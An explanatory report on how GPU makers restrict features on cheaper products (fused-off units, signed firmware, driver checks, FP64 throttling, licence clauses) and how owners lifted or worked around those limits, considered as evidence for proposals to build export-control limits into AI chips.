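# Vendor-imposed limits on GPUs and what they suggest about restricting AI chips

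## How one GPU design becomes several products

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that carries out many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images in video games, and GPUs now also run scientific simulations and train AI models. Two American companies, NVIDIA and AMD, dominate the market. Developing a new design takes time and money, so both companies create only a few per generation and sell each one as several products at very different prices. They disable, slow or forbid some functions on the cheaper products, a practice called feature segmentation.

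Customers have been trying to restore the missing functions for more than twenty years. People concerned with AI chips study how well these attempts have worked because some proposals would build legal restrictions into chips, using much the same mechanisms that GPU makers already use to protect their prices. Under offline licensing, for example, a chip would stop or slow down unless it held a valid signed licence for a set amount of use.

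### Flawed chips and damaged goods

Manufacturers disable parts of some GPUs so that they can sell chips with faults. A GPU consists largely of identical units repeated many times, and a manufacturing fault often spoils just one of them. The maker can test the finished chip, switch off the bad unit and sell the rest as a lesser model, a practice called binning. AMD explained how it does this at the Hot Chips conference in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD details how it built a product line-up*. The Radeon RX 9070 XT uses the whole chip, with 64 compute units and a 256-bit connection to memory. The RX 9070 uses the same chip with 56 units active, and the RX 9070 GRE uses it with 48 units and a 192-bit connection. AMD made seven products from this chip design and a smaller one.

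But AMD also disables units just to hit a lower performance target. When demand for the cheaper model exceeds the supply of flawed chips, a manufacturer can fill the remaining orders only by disabling units that work.

Deliberately damaging a product lets a seller charge different customers different prices. This is now the textbook explanation for the practice, and it comes from *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996). The classic example is a cheap laser printer that IBM introduced in 1990. According to the University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017), it was the same machine as the more expensive model except for a few extra chips that made it slower.

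Suppose a graphics card costs $100 to make, five gamers would each pay up to $300 for one, and a laboratory would pay up to $2,000. If the maker sells only one version, it does best to charge $2,000 and sell only to the laboratory, for a profit of $1,900. Suppose the maker can also sell a damaged version, with a function disabled that gamers never use, for which the laboratory would pay at most $400. The gamers buy the damaged card at $300. The laboratory buys the full card at $1,900, because at any higher price it would be better off with the damaged one. The maker's profit rises to $2,800, the gamers get cards, and the laboratory saves $100. Deneckere and McAfee pointed out that damaging goods can leave nobody worse off.

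Selling a damaged version alongside the full product is not always profitable. *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) gives a condition for when it is. Let v be what a customer would pay for the full product, λ(v) what the same customer would pay for the damaged one, and c the cost of making either. Selling both is profitable if the ratio (λ(v) − c) / (v − c) falls as v rises, around the price the maker would charge if it sold only the full product. If the damaged version is worth the same fraction of the full one to every customer, selling both is never profitable. A useful limit therefore has to restrict a function that high-paying customers need and the others would barely miss. The price gap also gives customers a reason to remove the limit. The laboratory in the example could save $1,600 by buying a gamer's card and restoring the missing function.

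McAfee's opening example is a Sharp DVD player that came in two models. The cheaper one could play European discs, but the plastic cover of its remote control hid the button for doing so. Enthusiasts cut a hole in the cover to reach the button.

### The five places a limit can sit

GPU makers can hide a limit more effectively than under a plastic cover, and where they put it largely determines who can remove it and who can change it later.

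| Where the limit sits | What an owner would have to change | Whether the maker can alter it after sale |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits that the maker never built or has fused off | The chip itself | No: nobody can add circuits or restore a blown fuse |
| Signed firmware | The firmware, which takes the maker's signing key or a flaw in the check | Yes, through an update, if the owner installs it |
| Driver check | Software on the owner's own computer, or the identity that the GPU reports to it | Yes, in each new driver version, if the owner installs it |
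| Licence server | The software that requests the licence, or the reply it receives | Yes, by granting or withholding licences |
| Contract terms | Nothing technical; the owner only has to break the terms | Yes, in the terms for later versions of the software |

A fuse in a chip is a one-time-programmable element that the maker sets at the factory. It can permanently disable a unit or record an identity. Makers have also cut units off with a laser, as Mannick (2010) recalled in *HIS AMD Radeon HD 6950 2GB Review*. Even the maker may be unable to restore a disabled unit. In February 2025, some of NVIDIA's new RTX 5090 cards turned out to have eight fewer render output units (the parts that write finished pixels to memory) than the specification promised. The hardware site TechPowerUp (2025) thought it unlikely that NVIDIA could re-enable the units if fuses had disabled them. NVIDIA offered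 replacement cards but no update, as Morales reported in *Nvidia explains the missing ROPs*. This is weak evidence that a maker can't reverse a fuse, because NVIDIA attributed the shortfall to a production fault and the missing units may never have worked.

Firmware is low-level code that runs on the card itself, including the video BIOS, which starts the card up. Signed firmware carries the maker's cryptographic signature, and the chip rejects firmware without it. NVIDIA's recent data-centre chips also keep some of their configuration in stored settings, or "knobs", which software can change without replacing firmware. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* lists knobs for NVLink, NVIDIA's fast direct connection between GPUs, and for sharing one GPU among virtual machines. Each knob has a value for the current session and a stored value that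 applies from the next start. A difference between products can therefore be just a stored value that firmware protects.

The driver is the program through which the host computer uses the GPU. It reads the GPU's device ID, which identifies the product, and can use it to determine which functions to offer. Around 2010, AMD's driver also compared some of the settings in a card's BIOS with a cryptographic hash (a checksum that is hard to forge). Legit Reviews' *Unlocking The AMD Radeon HD 6950 to 6970* warned that the driver would not recognise a card whose settings no longer matched.

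A licence server is a separate computer that grants permission for a set time or a set number of users. NVIDIA uses one for vGPU, its software for sharing a physical GPU among several virtual machines. The main contract is the end-user licence agreement (EULA) for NVIDIA's driver. bit-tech's *Nvidia clamps down on GeForce use in data centres* (2018) reported a new clause that barred most data-centre use of the driver for GeForce, NVIDIA's consumer line. The card itself does not enforce this clause.

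### The Radeon HD 6950

On 15 December 2010, AMD launched two graphics cards that used the same silicon, but firmware that owners could rewrite limited the cheaper one. The HD 6970 cost $369 and had 1,536 stream processors, the small arithmetic units that do the graphics work; the HD 6950 cost $299 and had 1,408, at a lower clock speed, according to Engadget's *AMD Radeon HD 6970 and HD 6950 launch assault on enthusiast gaming* (2010).

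Eleven days later, owners could bypass the limit. W1zzard (2010), in *AMD Radeon HD 6950 to HD 6970 Mod*, explained that AMD could lock the processor count with fuses or in the BIOS. It normally used fuses for production cards and the BIOS mostly for engineering samples and reviewers' cards, but this time it had shipped retail cards with the BIOS lock. Owners who replaced the card's BIOS with the HD 6970's got all 1,536 processors, and at equal clock speeds the card performed as well as the more expensive one. The cheaper card's power cap remained, and it reduced performance in a stress test until the owner raised it.

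Owners reported results for 696 cards. Of these, 672 worked perfectly after unlocking, 23 unlocked but drew faulty images, and one did not unlock. Evidence of how much of a product line is binning and how much is damaged goods is rare. The 23 cards with faulty images probably had bad units that AMD was right to switch off, but in about 97 percent of the cards AMD seems to have disabled units that worked. The figures come from volunteers, and an owner who played a few games without trouble could have missed a rare error, so the true share may be lower. Only a much lower share would change the conclusion that most of these cards had working units disabled.

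AMD could do little about cards it had already sold, but it could block unlocking on new ones, and there are signs that it did. In a forum thread that jijoslin (2011) started the following July, one reply said that some cards could still be unlocked and others no longer could. That is one user's impression, but the longer trend is clear enough. In February 2025, the 2010 guide's author wrote in the comments on TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Spotted with Missing ROPs, NVIDIA Confirms the Issue* that the BIOS had not set unit counts for ten years or more, because people could unlock them.

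### What signatures and rollback protection changed

NVIDIA began to require signed firmware in September 2014, with its Maxwell generation of chips. On 26 September, the NVIDIA engineer Andy Ritger told the developers of Nouveau, an open-source driver for NVIDIA cards, that only firmware signed by NVIDIA could now access certain aspects of the chip (Ritger 2014, *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security*). The list of restricted aspects was short, but he expected it to grow. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's GeForce GPU BIOS Signature Lock Finally Defeated By New Modding Tools* dates the check on the card's BIOS to the GeForce 900 series, the second wave of Maxwell, and says NVIDIA added it because people were loading false firmware onto graphics cards to cheat buyers. A later starting date also circulates, because NVIDIA's own account of firmware authentication in data-centre GPUs begins with the Volta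 V100 of 2017.

The check runs in stages, starting with a small processor inside the GPU, called Falcon in the chips of that period, whose first instructions are in read-only memory. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, which describes more recent chips, the hardware verifies the signature on the most trusted piece of firmware and runs it. That firmware then verifies the less trusted pieces before they start. The HD 6950 method fails here if the owner has changed even one setting in the BIOS file, because the signature no longer matches.

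Signature checks alone don't stop an owner from undoing a restriction added in a firmware update, because the previous version also has a valid signature and can be reinstalled. Rollback protection prevents this by storing on the chip the lowest version number it will accept, which can only go up. Petrie (2024) calls this a ratchet in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*. It lets a maker tighten a limit after sale, and the owner can't reverse the change once they have installed the update. NVIDIA has a similar restriction for Hopper, its 2022 generation of data-centre systems. According to its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, owners who use the company's security features can't return from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier.

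The ratchet blocks only firmware versions older than the minimum it enforces. Petrie notes that if NVIDIA signs a flawed release, owners can exploit it indefinitely on any chip they last updated before it came out. Anyone who steals the signing key can also make modified firmware look genuine. Some of the protection depends on a separate security chip called the CEC. When the CEC ran short, NVIDIA sold versions of its Ampere data-centre cards without it. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, these cards kept signature checks and rollback protection but could not revoke a compromised key or prove to an outsider which firmware they were running.

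Ritger told the Nouveau developers in 2014 that if the scheme had holes, they would find them. Almost nine years passed before anyone published a general way past the BIOS check, and it came from outside Nouveau. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA BIOS Signature Lock Broken, vBIOS Modding and Crossflash Enabled* (2023) reported that two hobbyists had independently released tools in August 2023 that loaded altered firmware onto GeForce cards up to the Turing generation of 2018. On newer cards, the tools could only swap in unaltered, signed firmware from another card. Even on the older cards, the gains were modest. Users could raise power limits, change voltages and make fans quieter, but they couldn't change the number of active cores because fuses fixed it.

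HotHardware found that the signatures got rid of most fake cards, but they also restricted people who weren't trying to turn a cheap card into an expensive one. Serious overclockers lost control of power and cooling, and the open-source driver, Nouveau, fell far behind. NVIDIA did not release the signed firmware that Nouveau needed for rendering on second-generation Maxwell cards until February 2016, in a batch that Courbot (2016) submitted to the Linux maintainers as *Signed firmware for NVIDIA Maxwell 2 GPUs*.

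### How to tell whether a limit held

Four measures make limits of such different kinds comparable.

- **Time until defeat** runs from the first sale to the first working method in public. It was eleven days for the HD 6950. People who find a method and keep quiet about it do not show up, so the real time may be shorter.
- **Share of performance restored** compares the result with the unrestricted product. The HD 6950 reached practically all of it. The tools of 2023 broke a much stronger lock and restored no disabled cores at all.
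- **Number of devices affected** covers both the cards on which a method works and, where anyone has counted, the cards on which owners used it.
- **Skill or cost needed** ranges from the "few mouse clicks" of TechPowerUp's *AMD Radeon HD 6950 Can be Unlocked to HD 6970* (2010) to laboratory work on each individual chip. Petrie considers cheap methods that work on thousands of chips the most important ones to guard against.

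An owner can get past a limit in three ways. They can *lift* it by restoring the function, as with the HD 6950. They can *work around* it by getting the same result without the function, for example by rewriting a program to avoid the slowed arithmetic. Or they can *substitute* a different product that does the job, bought from a rival maker or second-hand. Fuses and signatures protect only against lifting, because the other two methods leave the limit in place. For those two, the share of performance restored has to mean the share of the work that the owner can now get done, regardless of what the restricted chip can do.

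## Slowed double-precision arithmetic on consumer cards

Double-precision arithmetic, or FP64, uses 64 bits for each number and keeps about 16 significant decimal digits. Single precision, or FP32, uses 32 bits and keeps about seven. A simulation may take billions of steps, each of which rounds its result, and the rounding errors can add up until the answer is too inaccurate to use. Researchers who model molecules, materials, fluids and nuclear reactors therefore rely on FP64. Games need very little of it, because an error in the seventh digit doesn't visibly change a picture.

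This made FP64 an ideal function to restrict, and NVIDIA has sold nearly all its consumer cards with slow FP64 since its 2010 Fermi generation. At first it throttled FP64 units present in its largest chips, and later it left most of the units out.

### Throttled units and missing units

The ratio of FP64 to FP32 speed shows how tight the limit is. At 1:2, the best ratio NVIDIA offers, a chip does half as many FP64 operations per second as FP32 operations. Most of the ratios below follow from the number of results each block of a chip can deliver per clock cycle, as listed in NVIDIA's *CUDA C Programming Guide* (2012) and its more recent *CUDA C++ Best Practices Guide*. The Volta ratio follows from the V100's peak speeds of 7.8 teraflops (trillion operations per second) in FP64 and 15.7 in FP32, given in *Low Overhead Instruction Latency Characterization for NVIDIA GPGPUs* (2019).

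| Generation | Data-centre cards | Consumer cards | FP64 units in the consumer cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi (2010) | 1:2 | 1:8 (GTX 580), 1:12 (smaller chips) | GTX 580: present but throttled. Smaller chips: never built |
| Kepler (2012) | 1:3 (K20X) | 1:24 (GTX 680, GTX 780), 1:24 or 1:3 (GTX Titan) | GTX 680: never built. GTX 780: present but throttled. GTX Titan: present, with a switch |
| Maxwell (2014) | 1:32 | 1:32 | Never built |
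| Pascal (2016) | 1:2 (P100) | 1:32 | Never built |
| Volta (2017) | 1:2 (V100) | No GeForce cards | |
| Turing (2018) | 1:32 (T4) | 1:32 | Never built |
| Ampere (2020) | 1:2 (A100) | 1:64 | Never built |
| Hopper and Ada (2022) | 1:2 (H100) | 1:64 | Never built |
| Blackwell (2024–25) | 1:2 (B200), 1:64 (B300) | 1:64 | Never built |

Even these chips have a few FP64 units so that programs that need FP64 will run at all.

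The throttle was therefore short-lived and affected the largest chips of two generations. With Maxwell, NVIDIA gave up fast FP64 even on the GTX Titan X, whose predecessor had offered it. The hardware site AnandTech judged in a review that this change had made the Titan X a better card for graphics and FP32 (quoted in a forum thread by bcavnaugh, 2016, *When to Use Double Precision under NVIDIA Control Panel Manage 3D Settings*). FP64 units take up chip space that a gaming card can use for something else.

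### One chip, three prices

The Kepler chip GK110 shows how much the throttle mattered. NVIDIA sold it as the Tesla K20X for data centres, the GTX Titan for enthusiasts and the GTX 780 for gamers. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking GeForce GTX Titan 6 GB* reports that each of the chip's blocks has 64 FP64 units and that the Titan has 14 active blocks, for a total of 896 units.

Each of the Titan's 896 double-precision (FP64) units can do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, which count as two operations. At the card's base clock of 837 MHz, its FP64 speed is 896 × 2 × 0.837 billion operations per second, or 1.5 teraflops. By default, the card runs these units at one-eighth of their full rate, which leaves about 0.2 teraflops. A switch in NVIDIA's control panel restores the full rate.

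| Card | Price | FP32, teraflops | FP64, teraflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla K20X | almost $8,000 | 3.95 | 1.31 |
| GTX Titan, switch on | $999 | 3.9–4.5 | 1.3–1.5 |
| GTX Titan, switch off | $999 | 4.7 | 0.20 |
| GTX 780 | $649 | 4.2 | 0.17 |

With the switch on, the Titan delivered about eight times as much FP64 per dollar as the K20X. The K20X's speeds come from TechRadar's *Nvidia Tesla K20 GPU family powering the world's fastest computer*, and its approximate price comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce GTX Titan 6 GB*. TechPowerUp lists the GTX 780's price and speeds, as well as the Titan's price and its FP32 speed of 4.7 teraflops. With the switch off, the Titan's FP64 speed is one twenty-fourth of its FP32 speed, or 0.20 teraflops.

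The GTX 780 had 12 active blocks and thus 768 FP64 units. At its boost clock of 902 MHz, these could have reached 1.39 teraflops, but the throttle removed seven-eighths of that speed. Binning can explain why three of the chip's 15 blocks were inactive, but not the throttle. ArrayFire's *Explaining FP64 performance on GPUs* compares three later GK110 cards, the GTX 780 Ti, the GTX Titan Black and the Tesla K40c. All three had 15 active blocks and 2,880 FP32 cores, but only the GTX 780 Ti was limited to slow FP64.

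The Titan's default setting had an engineering reason. FP64 units use a lot of power, and they can't all run at full speed alongside the rest of the chip. Smith (2013), in *NVIDIA's GeForce GTX Titan, Part 1*, found that turning on fast FP64 disabled automatic overclocking and held the card at 837 MHz or below. NVIDIA told him that the clock could fall to 725 MHz under heavy load, which accounts for the lower figures in the table. But power use doesn't explain why GTX 780 owners had no switch at all. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce GTX 780 Review* attributed this to market segmentation, intended to stop the card from becoming a very cheap development board for scientific programs.

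NVIDIA still gave customers reasons to buy a Tesla instead of a Titan. Smith noted that the company had removed two things from the Titan: error-correcting memory, which catches bits that flip by accident, and features that help many GPUs work together. A developer could write and test a program on a Titan, but a supercomputing centre would still want the more expensive Tesla.

### What owners achieved

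Titan owners could turn on faster FP64 in NVIDIA's own settings program. In *GTX TITAN*, the programmer Solar Designer (2013), who was testing a card for the developers of the password-cracking program John the Ripper, found that FP64 was slow and learned of the setting from forum comments. In *Theoretical SP/DP GFLOPS of Titan Black when DP mode On/Off*, an owner in 2019 measured the advertised ratios of 1:24 with the mode off and 1:3 with it on, and did not have to restart the computer to switch.

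Owners of other cards asked for the same switch. In *Double precision performance GTX690 & Tesla K20*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, someone asked why the GTX 690 couldn't change modes. Another user replied that the card had no more FP64 units for software to switch on.

The throttled cards are the more interesting test, because their FP64 units were physically present. These reviews and forum threads contain no report of anyone restoring full-speed FP64 on a GTX 580 or GTX 780. They also don't establish whether NVIDIA put the throttle in fuses, in firmware or somewhere else. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that the limit was hard to remove, because most of the reviews date from the cards' launch, and from February 2013 an owner who wanted fast FP64 could buy a Titan instead. The Titan cost $350 more than a GTX 780, which is little compared with the time it takes to reverse-engineer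 a chip.

The throttle also had less effect than the ratios suggest because, as ArrayFire points out, many programs spend most of their time waiting for data from memory. An FP64 number is twice as large as an FP32 number, so such a program runs about half as fast in FP64 on most cards, throttled or not. Only programs that did a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data slowed by the full amount.

### Using two FP32 numbers for one FP64 number

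Owners who needed more precision could work around the limit without removing it. One method represents each number as the sum of two FP32 numbers, a large part and a small correction. For example, with seven decimal digits per part, π becomes 3.141593 − 0.0000003464102. This equals 3.1415926535898, which is correct to 14 digits.

The program then has to do arithmetic on pairs. To multiply a = a₁ + a₂ by b = b₁ + b₂, where a₂ and b₂ are the small corrections, it takes these steps:

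1. Multiply a₁ by b₁ and round the result to a single FP32 number, p.
2. Work out the rounding error, a₁b₁ − p. GPUs have an instruction, the fused multiply-add, that does this exactly.
3. Add a₁b₂ and a₂b₁ to that error. The program can ignore a₂b₂, which is too small to matter.
4. Add the total to p and split the result into a new pair.

NVIDIA itself uses this method in its quantum chemistry library, cuEST. The library switches to pairs of FP32 numbers for one computationally heavy part of the calculation when a chip's FP32 speed is at least 32 times its FP64 speed, according to NVIDIA's *Emulation and Mixed Precision in cuEST*. A pair has about 47 bits of precision, compared with 53 for FP64, and it can't represent numbers as large or as small.

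The method becomes more worthwhile as NVIDIA tightens the limit it avoids. If one operation on pairs takes 16 FP32 operations, pairs would be four times as fast as the FP64 units on a 1:64 card, but only 1.5 times as fast on a GTX 780, which has a ratio of 1:24.

### The Ozaki scheme

A more powerful workaround uses tensor cores, the units that NVIDIA added to its chips to multiply matrices (tables of numbers) for AI. Tensor cores are fast, but they work with low-precision numbers, such as 8-bit integers (INT8) or 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8). The Ozaki scheme splits one FP64 matrix multiplication into many low-precision ones and combines the results.

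The original version, Ozaki I, works much like long multiplication. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678 with a machine that only handles two-digit numbers, cut them into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78. The four small products are 12 × 56 = 672, 12 × 78 = 936, 34 × 56 = 1,904 and 34 × 78 = 2,652. Shift each to its proper place and add them up, and the total is 7,006,652, which is exactly right. For matrices, the steps are:

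1. Scale the numbers in each row of the first matrix and each column of the second so that they share a common exponent.
2. Cut every number into slices small enough for a tensor core.
3. Multiply the slices of one matrix by the slices of the other. As *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) explains, the slices are small enough for the tensor cores to do this without any rounding error.
4. Scale the products back and add them together in higher precision.

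Full FP64 accuracy requires splitting each matrix into seven or eight INT8 slices. Multiplying every slice of one matrix by every slice of the other takes up to 64 matrix multiplications, but the program can skip those whose results are too small to affect the final answer.

Ozaki II needs fewer multiplications because it uses remainders instead of slices. For example, 23 × 19 can be computed with the divisors 7, 9 and 11. Dividing 23 by each leaves remainders of 2, 5 and 1, and dividing 19 leaves 5, 1 and 8. The products of the matching remainders are 10, 5 and 8, which leave remainders of 3, 5 and 8 when divided by 7, 9 and 11 respectively. The only number from 0 to 692 with those three remainders is 437, which equals 23 × 19. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that there is only one such number as long as no two divisors share a common factor. For FP64 matrices, the program converts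 the entries to integers and uses 15 or 16 divisors of up to about 255. It needs one low-precision matrix multiplication per divisor.

The scheme predates the hardware that made it useful. *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 2012 paper. Researchers adapted it to 16-bit tensor cores in 2020 and to INT8 in 2024, and Ozaki II followed in 2025. *You Only Convert Twice* (2026) describes a version for 4-bit numbers.

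NVIDIA then made the workaround an official feature. In a June talk, Bayraktar (2025) announced that the company would add FP64 emulation to cuBLAS, its standard library for matrix arithmetic, in the second half of the year. Users would have to turn it on at first, and NVIDIA would later make it the default. NVIDIA's *Unlocking Tensor Core Performance with Floating Point Emulation in cuBLAS* describes the first release. The library calculates how many bits the matrices need and uses the ordinary FP64 units if emulation would be slower or less accurate. Developers don't need to rewrite programs that already use cuBLAS.

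### How fast and how accurate emulation is

NVIDIA tested the library on the RTX PRO 6000, a professional Blackwell card with the same 1:64 ratio as the gaming cards. Quantum Espresso, a widely used materials science program, ran 1.5 times as fast overall with the automatic settings. It ran nearly three times as fast with the precision cut to 39 bits, and the results still agreed to 12 decimal digits. Someone with such a card can therefore recover much of the lost performance without removing the limit.

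Świrydowicz and colleagues, who work for AMD, measured matrix multiplication on its own with an open-source version of Ozaki II. These are their results in teraflops for square matrices with 16,384 rows:

| GPU | Built-in FP64 | Emulated with INT8, 16 divisors | Emulated with FP8, 12 divisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | 69 | 124 | not tested |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36 | 131 | 64 |
| NVIDIA GB300 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 64 |

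The GB300 contains NVIDIA's B300 chip, whose FP64 units are very slow. Emulation makes the chip 58 times as fast at this task, and faster than the B200's FP64 units. NVIDIA's figure for the B200, 150 teraflops, is close to AMD's measurement, which suggests that AMD did not understate emulation's performance even though it competes with NVIDIA.

With small matrices of 1,024 rows, however, INT8 emulation on the B200 reached only 29 percent of the speed of the built-in units, because preparing the numbers and reassembling the results took longer than the multiplication. Emulation also needs a lot of memory. Two matrices with 40,960 rows and their product take 37.5 gigabytes, and Ozaki II with 16 divisors raised the total to about 120 gigabytes.

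Emulation gave good accuracy for ordinary matrices. Its results were identical on all three GPUs, down to the last bit, while the built-in FP64 results differed slightly. To try to break the scheme, the team multiplied the columns of one matrix by random powers of two and divided the matching rows of the other by the same amounts, which leaves the true product unchanged. Built-in FP64 still gave the right answer. The emulated answer lost accuracy even with modest factors, because small numbers lose digits when they share a scale with very large ones. It was visibly wrong once the factors reached about 2³⁴, or 17 billion.

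NVIDIA's library checks for such cases, unlike the open-source version in AMD's test. When it finds one, it uses more bits or returns to the built-in units, which are about 60 times slower on a B300. NVIDIA's chemistry library is a little less accurate instead. In many cases, its default settings keep the absolute error in the computed quantities to 0.0000001 or less, and users can choose higher accuracy.

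The most serious limit is that the Ozaki scheme only helps with matrix multiplication, so it restores almost none of the lost speed for an owner who simulates fluids or heat flow. Of the eleven scientific applications and benchmarks in AMD's study, ten did not depend mainly on matrix multiplication. The team estimates that emulation suits less than 10 percent of scientific computing. This estimate deserves some caution because AMD plans to sell a chip with strong FP64 units in 2027 and the sample of applications is small. Still, NVIDIA's success stories don't contradict the estimate, since they come mostly from materials science, where matrix multiplication dominates.

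### AI buyers didn't need FP64

Deep learning made the old FP64 limit almost irrelevant to NVIDIA's prices. Neural networks tolerate rounding errors well, so developers train and run them with 16-bit, 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers. An AI company that bought gaming cards instead of data-centre cards lost nothing through slow FP64. This may help explain why NVIDIA turned to other ways to separate its products, including the contract clause against GeForce cards in data centres. For the same reason, the reduced FP64 of the H800, an export variant for China, mattered little to AI developers there.

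Some scientific users also need less precision than they used to. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts now makes its daily forecasts in FP32, according to NVIDIA's article on cuBLAS.

The tensor cores in NVIDIA's B200 data-centre chip reach 37 teraflops in FP64 and 4,500 in FP8, a gap that *Improved Scaling for Fast Mode of Ozaki Scheme II* (2026) attributes to demand from AI. The previous chip, the H200, was faster in FP64, reaching 67 teraflops for matrix multiplication by NVIDIA's figures.

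NVIDIA cut FP64 speed on the B300 (Blackwell Ultra), its most expensive AI chip, almost to the level of a gaming card. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* gives 40 teraflops for the B200 and 1.39 for the B300. The preliminary specification in OpenZeka's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists 100 teraflops for a system of 72 GPUs, or 1.39 per GPU. NVIDIA's programming manual shows a drop from 64 FP64 results per clock cycle to two, and AMD measured 1.1 teraflops in practice. The B300 thus has roughly the FP64 speed of a 2013 GTX Titan with its double-precision switch on. NVIDIA also cut INT8, from about 4,500 trillion operations per second to 320, which is why FP64 emulation on this chip works much better with FP8.

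NVIDIA left FP64 units out of the B300 because most buyers would rather have more AI performance. This differs from the practice that began with Fermi, in which NVIDIA held back FP64 to sell a more expensive version of the same chip. The effect on scientists is the same or worse. Programs that were limited by memory speed are now limited by arithmetic speed. AMD's team calculated that about 100 of 131 pieces of scientific code would be limited this way on AMD's own MI455X, another AI chip with little FP64. The B300 can do only 0.17 FP64 operations for every byte it reads from memory, compared with 0.21 for the MI455X, so the number should be at least as high on the B300.

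NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, still has 33 teraflops of built-in FP64, and the company advertises 200 teraflops for emulated FP64 matrix multiplication. AMD is going back to separate products. It sells the MI455X for AI, with 5 teraflops of FP64, and plans the MI430X for scientists who need much more.

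## The 2017 ban on GeForce cards in data centres

In late 2017, NVIDIA changed the licence for its GeForce driver to keep gaming cards out of data centres. The cards' slow FP64 had not stopped AI companies from buying them. The new limit was a sentence in the licence, so the cards still ran just as fast in a data centre as before.

Under the heading "No Datacenter Deployment", NVIDIA stated that the software "is not licensed for datacenter deployment", with the one exception that "blockchain processing in a datacenter is permitted". People could therefore still fill a data centre with GeForce cards to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning coins by doing the calculations that secure the currency.

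### When the clause took effect

TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Forbids GeForce Driver Deployment in Data Centers* reproduced a customer notice in which the Japanese hosting company Sakura Internet dated the change to 30 November 2017. But The Register's *Nvidia* found a copy of the licence in Google's cache, dated 31 December, that lacked the clause.

Sakura's date is more credible, because people were already complaining about the clause in December. On 25 December, an Ubuntu Linux user quoted it in a bug report, Launchpad's *Wrong license information for NVidia proprietary driver* (2017). A few days later, Phantom107's *New NVIDIA EULA prohibits GTX/Titan cards in datacenters* (2017) linked to a CNBC article dated 27 December.

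Google's cached copy may have been NVIDIA's licence for its software in general, which was separate from its licence for GeForce software. In *Nvidia's change of licensing terms*, a discussion among developers of translation software, one person found the clause on NVIDIA's site only after asking for the GeForce version of the page.

### What the licence covers

NVIDIA sells the card but licenses the driver, and the licence covers only the driver. Someone who owns a GeForce card can therefore put it in a data centre, resell it or run it with other software. But these rights are of little use to a data centre without NVIDIA's driver, because Nouveau, an open-source driver, could not run programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computing on GPUs.

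The clause gets its force from copyright:

1. Installing a driver makes a copy of it, and copyright law generally requires the owner's permission for that.
2. NVIDIA gives permission through the licence, which a customer accepts by downloading or installing the driver.
3. The permission does not extend to data centres, and it ends automatically if the customer breaks any of the terms. The customer must then destroy every copy.
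4. Someone who installs the driver in a data centre anyway has, in NVIDIA's view, infringed its copyright as well as broken a contract.

The GeForce licence with the 2017 clause also restricts renting out cards in two other ways, which apply even if the rental company's building does not count as a data centre. It bars customers from using the driver to "provide commercial hosting services", so a hosting company cannot install the driver for its tenants. The licence covers only cards that the customer owns, so the tenants cannot install the driver themselves on the host's cards.

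For everyone else, whether the ban applies depends largely on what counts as a data centre, and NVIDIA did not define the term. A spokesperson told The Register that there were many types, but that they were typically larger installations, often in racks of several servers, that gave many users access to always-on GPUs. The spokesperson contrasted them with PCs and small networks for company and academic research.

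Customers had to guess what counted as a data centre. *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban*, a forum post hosted by the deep learning computer seller Lambda, argued that a small rack in an office could not reasonably count, but that a warehouse full of servers almost certainly would. Someone using the name Phantom107 was building a website that would render customers' 3D scenes on linked GeForce machines. A member of the team behind the rendering software replied with a definition from an internet standards document, which says a data centre exists to provide "application, compute, and/or storage services". Phantom107 was relieved, because customers would not be able to run their own programs on the machines. But a rendering website closely resembles an application service, so the definition arguably covered it.

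### NVIDIA's reasons and the price gap

NVIDIA said that it had never designed GeForce and Titan cards for data centres, where servers run day and night and have complex hardware, software and cooling needs. Its Tesla cards came with business support, a guaranteed supply and a three-year warranty for such work. The company told The Register that it added the clause to discourage "misuse" in large, demanding business environments.

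NVIDIA's explanation is partly right, since a gaming card's cooler often blows hot air at neighbouring cards, and a data centre that loses many cards may blame the manufacturer. But blockchain miners also run large numbers of cards day and night, so if NVIDIA mainly worried about heat and wear, it had little reason to exempt them. Instead of the ban, it could have refused warranty claims from data centres, which a technician at a medical research facility told The Register most institutions would have accepted.

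Critics thought NVIDIA wanted to protect sales of its Tesla cards. The Tesla V100 cost over $9,000, about 13 times as much as the GTX 1080 Ti, a top gaming card that cost $699. HotHardware's *NVIDIA EULA Update Forbids GeForce GPUs In Data Centers* put the V100's starting price at $8,000, and Morris (2018), in *Nvidia Bars Use of its Consumer Video Cards in Data Centers*, put it at nearly $10,000.

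The V100 was about 20 times as fast as the GTX 1080 Ti in FP64, at 7 teraflops against 0.355. In FP32, the GTX 1080 Ti reached about 11.4 teraflops (32 times its FP64 speed) and the V100 only 15.7, so the gaming card gave buyers around nine times as much FP32 performance per dollar. The V100's tensor cores narrowed this gap in value for neural networks that could use 16-bit numbers, but the gaming card was still much better value for many buyers.

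Charging different customers different prices also explains the exception for miners. An AI company might well pay $9,000 for a V100, but a miner probably wouldn't, so banning GeForce cards from mining would have lost NVIDIA sales without moving buyers to Tesla cards. HotHardware quoted a Reddit user who argued similarly that miners had other suppliers, while NVIDIA had a monopoly in machine learning. Morris suggested that NVIDIA saw cryptocurrency as a bubble and was happy to take short-term sales from it.

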